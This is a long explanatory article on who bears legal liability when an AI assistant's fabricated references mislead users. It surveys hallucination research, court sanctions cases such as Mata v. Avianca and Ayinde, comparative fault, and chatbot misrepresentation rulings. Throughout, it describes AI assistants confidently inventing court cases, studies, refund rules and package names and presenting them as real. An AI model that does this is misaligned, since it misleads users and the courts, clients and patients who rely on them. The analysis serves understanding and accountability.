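# Who should bear the harm when an AI assistant's fabricated reference misleads a user

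## What a fabricated reference is and who can lose by it

A fabricated reference cites a source that does not exist, such as a court case, a study, a policy page, a web address or a software package, but that an AI assistant presents as real. AI assistants are programs that answer questions, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Each runs on a language model, which has learned from a very large body of text which words tend to follow which. People rely on the assistants' references when they draft court papers, buy things, take medicine and write software. When a reference is fabricated, some lose money, data or their health. Legal responsibility for the loss may fall on the person who trusted the answer, the company that built the assistant, the business that offered it to customers, or somebody else who could have stopped the mistake.

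The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), an injury claim against an airline in a New York federal court. The claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that no court had issued. When the court and the airline's lawyers questioned the cases, the claimant's lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also generated. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. By 17 May 2026, Damien Charlotin's online database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, listed 1,455 rulings that deal with AI-fabricated material. By 10 October it listed 2,184, according to the software vendor Vaquill AI. Court cases dominate the record partly because proceedings are public and opponents have a reason to check every citation. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* reports that AI errors have also caught journalists,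 software developers, researchers and government consultants.

### Neighbouring errors

In the *Mata* filings, Charlotin counts ten instances of fabricated case law, one of false quotation and seven of misrepresented case law. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) draws similar distinctions using real court filings. In a misquotation, the source exists but the quoted words do not appear in it. In a misrepresentation, the source exists but does not support the claim. For example, one lawyer cited a real Pennsylvania decision for a point about defamation that does not appear in the decision. If an assistant gives a false answer without citing anything, that is an ordinary false statement.

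In practice, these errors differ in the check needed to catch them. Anyone with access to the right list can look up whether a case exists, but they have to read the case to find out whether it supports a claim. The second check is also harder for software. When Liu and colleagues had the model GPT-5 check legal briefs using search tools, it reliably caught non-existent cases but missed about one misrepresentation in six.

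Some references are part real and part invented. A citation may join the name of one case to the volume and page number of another, or list a real study under authors half of whom had nothing to do with it. It is sensible to call a reference fabricated only if the source it describes doesn't exist. If no court decided the named case, the reference is fabricated, even if its page number leads somewhere. If the study is real and only its details are wrong, the reference is inaccurate but not fabricated. A dead link isn't a fabrication either if the page once existed. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) counts a broken link as invented only if the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, holds no copy from any date.

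### Why models produce them and readers believe them

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces invented answers to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to imitate text. Some facts, such as spellings, follow patterns it can learn. Others, such as a person's birthday or the volume and page of a court decision, are arbitrary and can't be predicted from a pattern. The paper derives a minimum error rate for these facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. In the second stage, developers refine the model, and the usual tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" scores zero, so the tests reward guessing. Both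 stages affect references badly, because their form is easy to imitate but their details are arbitrary. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) found that GPT-4.1 reproduced the details of computer science papers almost word for word only when the papers had more than roughly 1,000 citations.

A made-up source persuades more than a bare assertion because a court or a research team seems to have reached the same conclusion, and the reader could apparently go and check. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested the effect on 303 people, who put their own questions to a chatbot and rated its answers. They trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the links were random ones left over from other people's questions, though relevant links did better. Participants checked the citations on only 193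 of the 1,976 answers that had any. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, studied 20 people using the assistant in Microsoft's web browser and found that citations made answers more trustworthy to them without making them feel a need to check. Both studies suggest that much of a link's persuasive effect doesn't depend on the reader opening it. But the tasks were low-stakes and the random links led to real pages, so neither study measures how a patient or a lawyer treats an invented source.

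### How often current assistants invent references

In the newest measurements, the share of references that are fabricated ranges from zero to more than half, depending on the model, whether it looks things up, and the kind of source.

*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026), a November 2026 test of 33 models on questions drawn from Thai court decisions, reports the lowest figures. It checked each statute section that a model cited against a collection of Thai statutes. Working from memory, Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of the 6,157 sections it cited, and Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra invented 0.2%, while Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, a small model that anyone can download, invented 53.0%. With a tool for searching the statutes, all 13 proprietary models were at or near zero, but some small models that seldom or never used the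 tool still invented about a fifth of their citations. This check can miss wrong citations, because sections are numbered in order and a wrong guess often matches a real section, which may not be the right one for the case.

Medical studies are harder for models to cite correctly. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed a reference from each of 69 published passages and asked models without web search to supply it. The five models released in 2026 answered with a non-existent paper 35.3% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of the 26, at 10.2%, but it declined to answer about half of the requests, and 21.3% of the references it did give were invented. The test includes no models released after May 2026, and its prompts demanded a complete reference, which encourages guessing.

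Progress has not been steady either. Liu and colleagues gave 92 legal drafting requests to eight successive default models of the free version of ChatGPT. Early models invented or mismatched about a quarter of their case citations. The rate was 1.23% for a mid-2024 release of GPT-4o, but 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. Newer models also put more citations into each document, so there is more to check.

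Web search makes fabricated references less common but doesn't eliminate them. Rao and colleagues studied ten assistants with web search, mostly from 2025, and found that between 3% and 13% of the web addresses cited had probably never existed. When they gave three models a tool that tests links, fewer than 1% of the links in the final answers were broken. A business that gives its customers a small model without search therefore runs a much higher risk than one that pays for a leading model with search.

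All such figures depend on the list used for checking, because a real source that is missing from the list may seem invented. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) checked the same AI-written legal text against two snapshots of one national registry, taken ten weeks apart. The share of citations that seemed invented was 15–21% with one snapshot and 0.1–1.1% with the other.

Two other widely quoted numbers do not measure how often assistants invent references. A 2025 article cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* reports error rates of 17–33% for legal research tools, but these cover errors of all kinds, not just invented cases. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 146,932 non-existent references entered four large collections of scientific papers in 2025, but this includes only those that human authors left in their papers.

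### The parties, the harms and the two kinds of liability

Four parties are involved closely enough with a fabricated reference that they might have to bear the harm it causes. The developer is the company that builds and supplies the AI model or assistant. The deployer is a business that offers an assistant, often one built on another company's model, to its own customers or staff. A registry keeps a list where people can look up a reference or claim a name, such as a case-law database, a domain name registry or an index of software packages. The user asks the assistant and acts on its answer. One company can hold two of these roles. The person harmed may be someone outside all four, such as a lawyer's client, who may never learn that the lawyer used an assistant.

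The kind of harm matters because the law protects some interests more than others. Bodily injury and property damage get the strongest protection. Pure economic loss, meaning money lost without either of these, gets much less. American and English courts are wary of awarding it for mere carelessness, since one false statement can cost many people money. A hospital bill is not pure economic loss, because it follows from an injury. Lost data is harder to classify, since a deleted file can be precious even though the computer that held it still works. Harm to reputation can reach people who took no part. Citizen Digital's *Courts cracking down on AI-assisted legal briefs* reported a warning from a New York judge, Linda Kevins, that invented opinions may damage the judges whose names appear on them.

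Liability takes two main forms. Under fault-based liability, a defendant pays only if they failed to take reasonable care, so the dispute is about what a careful developer, shop or lawyer would have done. Under strict liability, the claimant does not have to prove carelessness, but in a claim over a product they must normally still show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

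The choice between a fault rule and a strict rule decides who bears the losses that care does not prevent. Suppose a developer has taken every reasonable precaution and its assistant still invents one reference in 5,000. The person who receives that reference has no claim against the developer under a fault rule, but under a strict rule the developer may have to pay if a court accepts that the answer was a defect. As invented references become rarer in the best models, a larger share of the remaining losses will occur despite reasonable care. Under either rule, the claimant's own carelessness can reduce the award or defeat the claim (comparative fault).

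### Five test cases

The following cases are invented. In each of them the reference pointed to nothing when the assistant produced it.

1. A lawyer files a brief that cites a precedent an assistant invented. The court fines the lawyer $5,000, and the client loses $50,000. The two sums raise different problems. The fine punishes the lawyer's own conduct, and would punish less if the lawyer could pass it on to a developer. The client did nothing careless, but must show that the invented case caused the loss, and a weak claim might have failed with genuine authorities too. The reverse also happens: Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers still win despite invented citations, because they were right on the merits, Citizen Digital reported.

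2. A shop's chatbot tells a customer about a refund rule that appears nowhere in the shop's policies. The customer buys in reliance on it, and the shop refuses to refund $600. No outside authority can settle what the rule is, since a shop makes its own refund policy and could make this one true by honouring it. The shop never wrote or approved the rule, yet the customer heard it through the shop's own channel. The sum is also too small to justify hiring a lawyer.

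3. A patient asks an assistant how much of a medicine to take. The answer gives a harmful dose and supports it with a study that nobody ever carried out. The patient follows it and has $40,000 of hospital costs. The harm is the most serious of the five and the user is the least able to judge the answer, although a pharmacist could have corrected it in a minute. It is also unclear what did the damage. The dose would have been just as harmful without the study, so the citation matters only if the patient would otherwise have doubted the advice.

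4. An assistant recommends a software package under an invented name. A stranger has since registered the name and attached harmful code to it. A programmer installs the package and loses family photographs and client files. Here looking the name up gives false comfort, because by the time the programmer does so the package exists. A deliberate wrongdoer stands between the assistant's error and the loss, and that person may be impossible to find. The photographs have no market price, while the files have commercial value and may belong partly to other people.

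5. A litigant submits filings built on invented cases, and the opponent spends $30,000 answering them. The opponent never used the assistant and never believed it; the money went on showing that the cases did not exist. A claim that depends on trusting a false statement therefore fits badly, and the loss is purely economic. The litigant may have no lawyer, no subscription to a legal database and no money to pay with. Liu and colleagues describe how the work of checking moves to opposing lawyers, court clerks and judges whenever the person filing skips it.

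## The user's duty to check, and the cases on invented citations

When a court filing cites a case that does not exist, judges hold the person who signed the filing responsible. In American federal courts, this follows from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. A lawyer or self-represented litigant who signs a filing certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, they believe its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. Anyone who looks up an invented case will fail to find it, so citing one is strong evidence that the signer did not check the citation.

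A signer can't pass this responsibility to somebody else. Sharp (2025), in *R (Ayinde) v The London Borough of Haringey*, the leading English judgment, places the duty to check equally on lawyers who use AI for research and on those who rely on another person's AI research. Sharp saw no difference between this duty and lawyers' existing responsibility for the work of their trainees and for what they find through an internet search. A later incident supports the comparison with internet searches. According to a report quoted by the blogger guestposter (2026), in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?*, a senior Crown prosecutor cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court in autumn 2026, and the Guardian understood that it came from an AI answer that appeared during a search.

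Lawyers must check their citations whichever tool they use. In *United States v. Farris* (April 2026), a lawyer had used CoCounsel, an AI assistant made for the legal profession. The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit said the risk of error remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers", Vaquill AI reports. The duty also applies when no AI is used. On 4 December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court ruled on a criminal appeal brief that contained two fictitious citations. The lawyer who wrote it denied that AI had written the passage. The court struck out the citations and the arguments attached to them, referred the matter to its disciplinary counsel and repeated that lawyers must verify their authorities either way, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026).

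Checking that a case exists takes very little effort, and the economic argument for making users check starts from that fact. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes a free lookup page, run by the nonprofit Free Law Project, that takes a citation and shows the American case it belongs to.

### The main rulings

The line of cases begins with *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* (Southern District of New York, 2023), a claim against an airline in which a filing cited six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Judge Castel found that the lawyer who signed the filing had read it only for style and had looked up none of the cases, because he trusted the colleague of more than 25 years who had written it. That colleague had searched for one of the decisions, failed to find it and kept silent. Castel based his finding of bad faith on this avoidance and on false statements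 to the court. He wrote that the record would look quite different if the lawyers had owned up once the airline questioned the cases. The sanctions included a $5,000 penalty and letters to the client and to each judge whom ChatGPT had named as an author of an invented decision.

*Ayinde* concerned a man who wanted a London council to house him while it reviewed his case. His barrister's written argument cited five cases that did not exist, one of them under the reference number of a real decision about a charity's business rates. In April 2025 the first judge could not establish that AI was to blame, but ordered the barrister and the law centre that had instructed her to pay £2,000 each towards the council's wasted costs. He also referred them to their regulators, as New Law Journal's *Judge highlights perils of fake cases* (2025) reported. Two senior judges then considered the case together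 with *Al-Haroun*, in which 18 of 45 cited cases did not exist. The client in *Al-Haroun* had done the research himself, using AI tools among other sources, and his solicitor had not checked it.

The judges decided against contempt proceedings in both cases. Contempt requires that a person knew the material was false or had no honest belief that it was true, so carelessness is not enough. But Sharp warned that public criticism alone would rarely be sufficient, and that courts would ask in future what the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers had done to prevent such errors.

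In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (September 2025), a California appeal court found that 21 of the 23 quotations in an opening brief were fabricated. Most were attributed to real cases, so they were misquotations rather than fabricated references, but a few of the cases did not exist. The lawyer had used ChatGPT to improve his drafts and had not read the cases. The court fined him $10,000, payable to the court. It awarded the opposing side nothing, partly because its lawyers had not noticed the fabrications.

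The Alabama Supreme Court went further on 24 April 2026. McCool (2026), in *Laurie Ibach and Mark Stewart v. Bruce Stewart*, lists page after page of invented cases, false quotations and irrelevant authorities in two briefs over a family trust. The lawyer admitted using AI, but the judgment does not name the tool. After the opponent exposed the errors in the first brief, the lawyer apologised in a footnote to the second for misquoting two articles and promised that "the mistake will not recur". Later in the same footnote, he cited two non-existent cases. The court ordered him to pay the opponent's $17,200 in fees and costs, charged him double court costs and referred him to the state bar. Another lawyer must co-sign anything he files there in future. The court also dismissed his clients' appeal.

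Later rulings have mostly followed this harder line. In June 2026 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit fined the lawyers in *Lnu v. Blanche* $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months, according to Vaquill AI. A federal judge in Alabama barred a lawyer from practising in the district after finding that he had destroyed evidence of his AI use, according to Mealey's *Lawyer Suspended; Court ‘Deeply Troubled’ By Conduct In Wake Of AI Questions* (May 2026).

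This is partly because some judges no longer think small fines work. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (July 2025), another Alabama case, lawyers defending prison officials filed five citations that ChatGPT had invented. The Northern District of Alabama (2025) said reprimands and modest fines were not enough of a deterrent. The judge removed three lawyers from the case and made them show the order to every client, according to Alabama Political Reporter's *Judge sanctions Alabama lawyers over fake AI citations in filing* (2025). The judge did not sanction two of their colleagues on the case.

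Large sums are still unusual. Vaquill AI counted the American entries involving lawyers in Charlotin's database on 12 October 2026 and found a dollar figure in 158 of 587, with a median of $3,000. The largest was $110,204, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. Most of that sum was the other side's legal fees, and the court had found that the lawyers deleted fake cases but kept the claims those cases were cited to support. In several of these rulings, the judges wrote that the penalty would have been lighter if the lawyers had promptly told the truth.

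### How many cases there are, and who files them

Robert (2026) reported in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. The number Charlotin logged each quarter fell during 2026, from 462 in the first to 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to that date. He credits better models and tools for most of the decline, which fits the leading models' low rates of invention in current tests. But recent rulings can take time to reach the database, and courts may have become less inclined to write about a familiar problem.

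The database lists decisions in which a court discussed AI use more than in passing and found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. Some entries record only a warning, not a punishment. Charlotin also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed.

*Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, by Pfefferkorn at Stanford, takes the most detailed look at the lawyers involved. Pfefferkorn downloaded the American entries on 9 October 2025 and kept those that involved a lawyer or paralegal. Removing a duplicate and two misclassified cases left 114, covering June 2023 to early October 2025. Of the 129 firms and public offices involved, 65 were lawyers practising alone and 51 were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers, together 90% of the total. The lawyer at fault acted for the claimant in 56% of cases and for the defendant in 31%. Only 34 cases named the AI tool,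 most often ChatGPT (18 cases), followed by tools from the legal publisher Westlaw (six).

Small firms may check less because they have less time and fewer staff, as Pfefferkorn suggests. The counts alone can't establish that, since they don't show how many filings small firms make or how often they use AI. ChatGPT's lead may likewise reflect only how many lawyers use it. The data also leave out invented cases that large firms catch before filing.

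Pfefferkorn left out 160 cases involving people who represented themselves. They outnumbered the lawyers then, and they still do. Vaquill AI counted 885 entries involving self-represented people in the United States by October 2026. In the United Kingdom, of 100 confirmed or suspected entries in Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), 64% involved self-represented people and 18% involved lawyers. Lee warns that these shares do not measure which group makes more errors.

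The duty to check applies both to lawyers and to people without one. In *Matter of Julien v. Arthur* (2026), a child custody case, a New York appeal court held that people can be sanctioned for filing an appeal brief with unverified AI text that contains false information, even if they have no lawyer, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* (2026). But a court can fairly expect more of lawyers, who are trained to recognise a doubtful case and usually have access to a legal database. Lawyers can also lose their licence. A tenant facing eviction may have neither the training nor the database, and may be using an assistant because a lawyer costs too much. A free lookup page narrows the gap, but only for people who suspect that an assistant might invent a case.

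### What happens to the client

Courts generally try to punish the lawyer and spare the client. Rule 11 forbids courts from fining a client who has a lawyer solely for a baseless legal argument. But a client can still lose the case because of the lawyer's conduct. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue* (2026), a federal trademark case in New York, the defendant's lawyer kept filing false citations after the other side had exposed the first ones. The judge entered a default judgment, so the defendant lost without a decision on the merits, the New York State Bar Association reports.

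The judges in *Ibach* disagreed about whether clients should have their case dismissed over their lawyer's invented citations. Justice Cook agreed to the dismissal only because the lawyer had repeated the offence after apologising, and wrote that courts should generally direct sanctions at lawyers. Justice Sellers dissented from the dismissal, arguing that a lawyer is the client's agent and that these clients could hardly have authorised citing cases that did not exist. The majority refused to let the clients file new briefs because their opponent would then have had to answer a second set.

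The disagreement may have made no practical difference to these clients. Sellers would have upheld the lower court's ruling against them because he found no error in it. The claimant in *Mata* also lost for an unrelated reason, since he had sued too late. Some clients even succeed in part. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a course, but granted part of his motion.

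A client who loses because of an invented case can sue the lawyer for malpractice, known in England as professional negligence. The client has to show that the lawyer fell below the standard of a competent practitioner and that this caused the loss. The sanctions rulings make it easy to show that the lawyer fell below the standard. The Bar Council, which represents barristers in England and Wales, warned in January 2024 that misleading a court with AI output would count as "incompetent and grossly negligent" even if inadvertent, and that negligence claims might follow. Causation is much harder to prove, as *Ibach* and *Mata* suggest. None of the sanctions rulings awarded a client damages, because sanctions hearings do not decide malpractice claims.

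### What the sanctions cases leave open

The more than 2,000 rulings on invented citations do not establish that users, rather than developers, should bear the harm from fabricated references. In McCool, the court wrote that the root of the problem "does not lie with AI itself" but with lawyers who fail to verify. However, no developer was a party to that appeal, and nobody argued about how the tool was designed, tested or sold. The court had to decide whether a lawyer had breached a duty to the court, and a lawyer can breach that duty completely even when a developer has also been careless.

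The amounts are also a poor guide to how a loss should be divided. Rule 11 limits a penalty to what is needed to deter repetition, so the $5,000 in *Mata* does not measure the losses the invented cases caused. Awards of legal fees come closer to compensation, but they cover only the opponent's costs, and only people who took part in the case can be ordered to pay them.

The record also has too little detail to compare developers. Vaquill AI found a named tool in only 117 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers. It can also be unclear whether a lawyer used AI at all. Newsroom America reported that the site newswire.nz noticed one incident tracker had listed the Nebraska case under generative AI, although the lawyer denied using it and the court made no finding. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings contain no errors, or how many contain errors that opponents and judges missed.

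### Dividing a loss by comparative fault

A court can divide a loss between user and developer only in a civil claim for damages, and only if the developer is legally liable for some of it. If the user was also careless, the judge or jury assigns each side a percentage of the fault, and the rules on comparative fault determine how much the user recovers. Suppose a user loses $20,000 by relying on a fabricated reference, and a jury puts 60% of the fault on the user and 40% on the developer. Under the pure comparative fault rule, which California and New York follow, the user recovers 40% of the loss, or $8,000.

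In most American states, a claimant whose share of the fault reaches a set cut-off recovers nothing. Texas bars a claimant who bears more than half the fault, so this user would recover none of the $20,000. Nebraska also bars a claimant who bears exactly half. Alabama and a few other places keep an older rule, contributory negligence, under which any fault that helped cause the loss normally defeats a negligence claim. England has no fixed cut-off, and its courts reduce the award by whatever share they think just.

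| User's share of the fault | Pure rule | No recovery above 50% | No recovery at 50% or above | No recovery with any fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $16,000 | $16,000 | $16,000 | $0 |
| 50% | $10,000 | $10,000 | $0 | $0 |
| 60% | $8,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A small difference in the percentage can therefore greatly change what the user recovers. Under the Texas rule, a user found 50% responsible receives $10,000, and a user found 51% responsible receives nothing. Juries have no formula for choosing between 50% and 51%.

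The sanctions cases help predict how much fault a court would assign to a lawyer. A lawyer has a professional duty to check, can check within minutes, and has had public warnings since 2023. The lawyer's share of fault seems likely to be well above half, which would bar the lawyer's own claim in most states. This reasoning doesn't apply to a patient or a shop's customer, because they certified nothing and have no professional duty to look for the source behind an answer. A court could still find them careless, but it would need other grounds, such as a clear warning that they ignored.

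### The lawyer's fine and the client's $50,000

In the first test case, the lawyer should bear the $5,000 fine because it punishes the lawyer's own conduct. Whether the client can recover the $50,000 depends on what would have happened with a proper brief. In most American states, the client must prove that they would probably have won, a requirement known as the case within a case. The lawyer therefore owes the full $50,000 if the claim had a 70% chance of succeeding but nothing if it had a 40% chance, even though the brief was just as bad. English courts usually value the lost chance instead, so they would award about $35,000 for the first claim and $20,000 for the second. The English approach suits invented citations better because they often appear in weak cases, where an assistant may have supplied authority that no genuine search could find.

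Comparative fault would not normally reduce the client's award, since the client did nothing careless. It might if the client had supplied the research, as in *Al-Haroun*. A lawyer who has paid the client could ask the developer to contribute, but would first have to establish that the developer was liable for the client's loss. If a court then put 10% of the blame on the developer, the developer's share of the $50,000 would be $5,000.

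### The opponent's $30,000

In the fifth test case, the opponent spent $30,000 answering a litigant's invented cases. Sanctions can compensate the opponent. American litigants usually pay their own lawyers whether they win or lose, but a court can make the person who filed the fabrications pay the cost of exposing them, as the court did in *Ibach* when it awarded $17,200. In England, a court can order a lawyer to pay wasted costs if the lawyer acted improperly, unreasonably or negligently, the conduct caused unnecessary expense, and the order is just in the circumstances. The opponent did nothing wrong, so the award is not reduced for shared fault.

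The opponent may not receive the money, however. *Noland* suggests that an opponent who fails to spot the fabrications may get nothing. Even lawyers don't always pay promptly. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York federal judge ordered a lawyer to pay his opponents nearly $39,000, saying he had given them the "runaround" when they tried to collect. If the litigant cannot pay, the opponent bears the loss. That gives opponents a reason to seek the money from the developer, and the insurer Nippon Life has sued OpenAI over costs of this kind.

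## Negligent misrepresentation by the business that deploys a chatbot

When a shop refuses to honour a refund rule that its chatbot invented, the customer can sue for negligent misrepresentation, a claim for loss suffered by reasonably relying on a careless false statement. The best-known chatbot ruling on this claim is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from a body that hears small claims in British Columbia. Under the test it applied, a claimant must prove five elements:

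1. Duty of care: the defendant had to take care over what it told the claimant.
2. False statement: the statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
3. Carelessness: the defendant did not take reasonable care to get it right.
4. Reasonable reliance: the claimant acted on the statement, and it was reasonable to do so.
5. Loss: the claimant lost money as a result.

This is fault-based liability, so a shop that took proper care should win even if its chatbot was wrong.

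### Why the duty of care is narrow

Because courts are wary of compensating pure economic loss, they limit who can sue over a careless statement.

Before the English case *Hedley Byrne v Heller*, decided in 1963 and reported in 1964, people who lost money through careless words usually needed a contract with the speaker to recover it. An advertising agency asked whether a client was financially sound, and the client's bank gave a favourable reference "without responsibility". The agency relied on it and lost £17,000. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that a duty of care can arise without a contract. Legal Helpdesk Lawyers' *Hedley Byrne & Co Ltd v Heller & Partners Ltd* (1963) summarises the conditions: the adviser has a special skill, the other person trusts the adviser to take care, and the adviser knows or ought to know that. The agency still lost because the bank had refused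 responsibility from the start.

The duty does not extend to everyone who relies on the statement. In the UK Supreme Court's *Banca Nazionale del Lavoro SPA v Playboy Club London Limited and others* (2018), a bank carelessly gave a credit reference for a man who later defaulted. A casino that relied on the reference lost its claim because the bank had addressed it to another company and did not know that the casino was behind the request.

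Many American courts follow section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of the law on civil wrongs. Under this section, anyone who carelessly supplies false information to guide other people's business transactions must compensate those who justifiably relied on it. The supplier must have given the information in the course of business, or in a deal in which they had a financial interest. The claimant must belong to the limited group that the supplier meant to guide, or knew the recipient would pass the information to, and the loss must come from the kind of transaction the supplier had in mind.

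In an example from the casebook chapter *Economic Harm*, a company asks an accountant for figures to show Bank B, which may lend it $50,000. The company instead shows them to Bank A, which lends the money and loses it. The accountant owes Bank A no duty. If the company had said only that it would approach some bank, the accountant would owe a duty to whichever bank made the loan.

The chapter also reprints *Nycal v. KPMG* (1998), in which Massachusetts's highest court adopted section 552. An investor had paid $16 million in cash and $18 million in stock for shares in a company that later went bankrupt. The investor said it had relied on KPMG's audit, but the court held that KPMG owed it no duty because KPMG had not known about the purchase when it wrote the report. The court refused to protect every reader an auditor could foresee, quoting Judge Benjamin Cardozo's 1931 warning about liability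 "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

### Fraud, contract and consumer law

The same false answer can support other claims, which differ in what the customer must prove and what they can win.

| Claim | What the customer must prove about the shop | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Negligent misrepresentation | It carelessly made a false statement | Money to reverse the effect of the statement |
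| Fraud | It knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was true | The same, sometimes with punitive damages |
| Breach of contract | It promised the refund as part of the sale | The promised refund, or its value |
| Consumer protection | It misled consumers, often whether or not it was careless | Depends on the statute: damages, a fine or an order to stop |

Fraud rarely fits when a chatbot invents a rule, because nobody at the shop knew it would do so. That changes if staff learn about the false answer and leave the chatbot running. Negligent misrepresentation does not require dishonesty, but according to *Negligent Misrepresentation*, a guide to Arizona law, courts have been hesitant about liability for careless words and have attached limits that do not apply to fraud.

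A contract claim avoids the dispute about carelessness. The Canadian technology lawyer Sookman cites *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), in which an American appeals court held an insurer to a policy renewal that its computer had issued. But the customer must show that the refund rule became part of the contract, and the shop's written terms may contradict it.

The best claim also depends on the jurisdiction. Under England's Misrepresentation Act 1967, a business whose false statement led a customer to contract with it must pay damages unless it proves that it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. Illinois courts, by contrast, generally allow negligence claims over purely economic loss from false statements only against businesses that supply information to guide others, and an ordinary shop may not qualify.

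### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot said that a customer who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in its answer linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought a ticket each way and applied within a week. The airline admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but refused to refund the difference in fare. The chatbot misdescribed a real policy, so this was not quite a fabricated reference, but that distinction does not matter for a negligent misrepresentation claim.

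The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, found in one sentence that the airline owed a duty of care because it was selling a service to Moffatt. He did not have to consider liability to an indeterminate class of readers.

**False statement.** The airline did not defend the answer as accurate. It argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. Sookman quotes Justice Punnett stating the same principle in an earlier British Columbia judgment: "Liability is not avoided by automating the actions in question."

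The reasoning on carelessness is the weakest part of the decision. Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care, but mentioned no evidence about how it had built, tested or monitored the chatbot, and the airline had supplied none. Sookman suggests that the airline might have argued that the answer was wrong but not negligent, by explaining how it had trained and tested the chatbot.

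**Reliance.** Air Canada said the correct rule was on the linked page. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another.

In assessing the loss, Rivers set out to put Moffatt in the position they would have been in without the false statement. Moffatt had said they would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare, so without the statement they might not have flown at all. Rivers instead compared the price Moffatt paid with a bereavement fare of C$380 each way plus taxes and charges, which an Air Canada agent had quoted by telephone. He awarded C$650.88, close to what Air Canada would have paid if it had honoured the chatbot's answer. Interest of C$36.14 and tribunal fees of C$125 brought the total to C$812.02. The fares and taxes listed in the decision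 give damages of C$670.88, but two addition errors of C$10 each reduced the award.

The decision is a weak precedent. Business Law Today, an American Bar Association publication, points out that the decision did not come from a court. Rivers decided the case on written submissions, with Moffatt unrepresented and an employee representing the airline. The airline relied on its contract terms but never produced them, so a better-prepared defendant might do better.

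The decision also does not establish that the chatbot used generative AI. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) presents the case as one about AI hallucinations, but the airline gave the tribunal no information about the technology. Moffatt's conversation was nearly three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Sookman later added that, according to a Canadian Bar Association magazine, the chatbot was not built with AI.

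This matters most in deciding whether the business was careless. If staff wrote the chatbot's answers in advance, they could have read the wrong one before any customer saw it, but nobody can read all of a language model's answers beforehand. A business might show that it gave the model the right policy, tested it thoroughly and still got a rare wrong answer. *Moffatt* offers no guidance on whether that business was careless.

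### Later decisions

A German case involved an AI chatbot used by Aesthetify, a beauty-treatment company run by two doctors who appear in public as Dr Rick and Dr Nick. The chatbot described them as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, which they were not, and as specialists in aesthetic medicine, a title that does not exist. Aesthetify said that its contractor had trained the chatbot only on the company's own material, which contained no such claim.

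On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm nevertheless treated the chatbot's answers as Aesthetify's own conduct. Härting's *A chatbot gone astray* explains that the court relied on the company's responsibility for the chatbot and its ability to influence the answers. After a complaint, Aesthetify had stopped the false answers by adding an instruction and a keyword filter.

The claimant, a consumer association suing under unfair competition law, won an order against the false claims and €260 in costs without having to prove that any customer had lost money. The court added that Aesthetify would have lost even if the test had been whether it took reasonable precautions, because patients were bound to ask about specialist qualifications and the problem was easy to fix. A customer suing over an AI chatbot could use the same reasoning to prove carelessness. The ruling may still be overturned.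 CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed it in June as not final, with an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice allowed.

Later that month a Munich court, LG München I (2026), held that a search engine's AI overviews were the operator's own content. The claim concerned businesses that the overviews had described falsely, so the ruling does not decide what a misled reader can recover.

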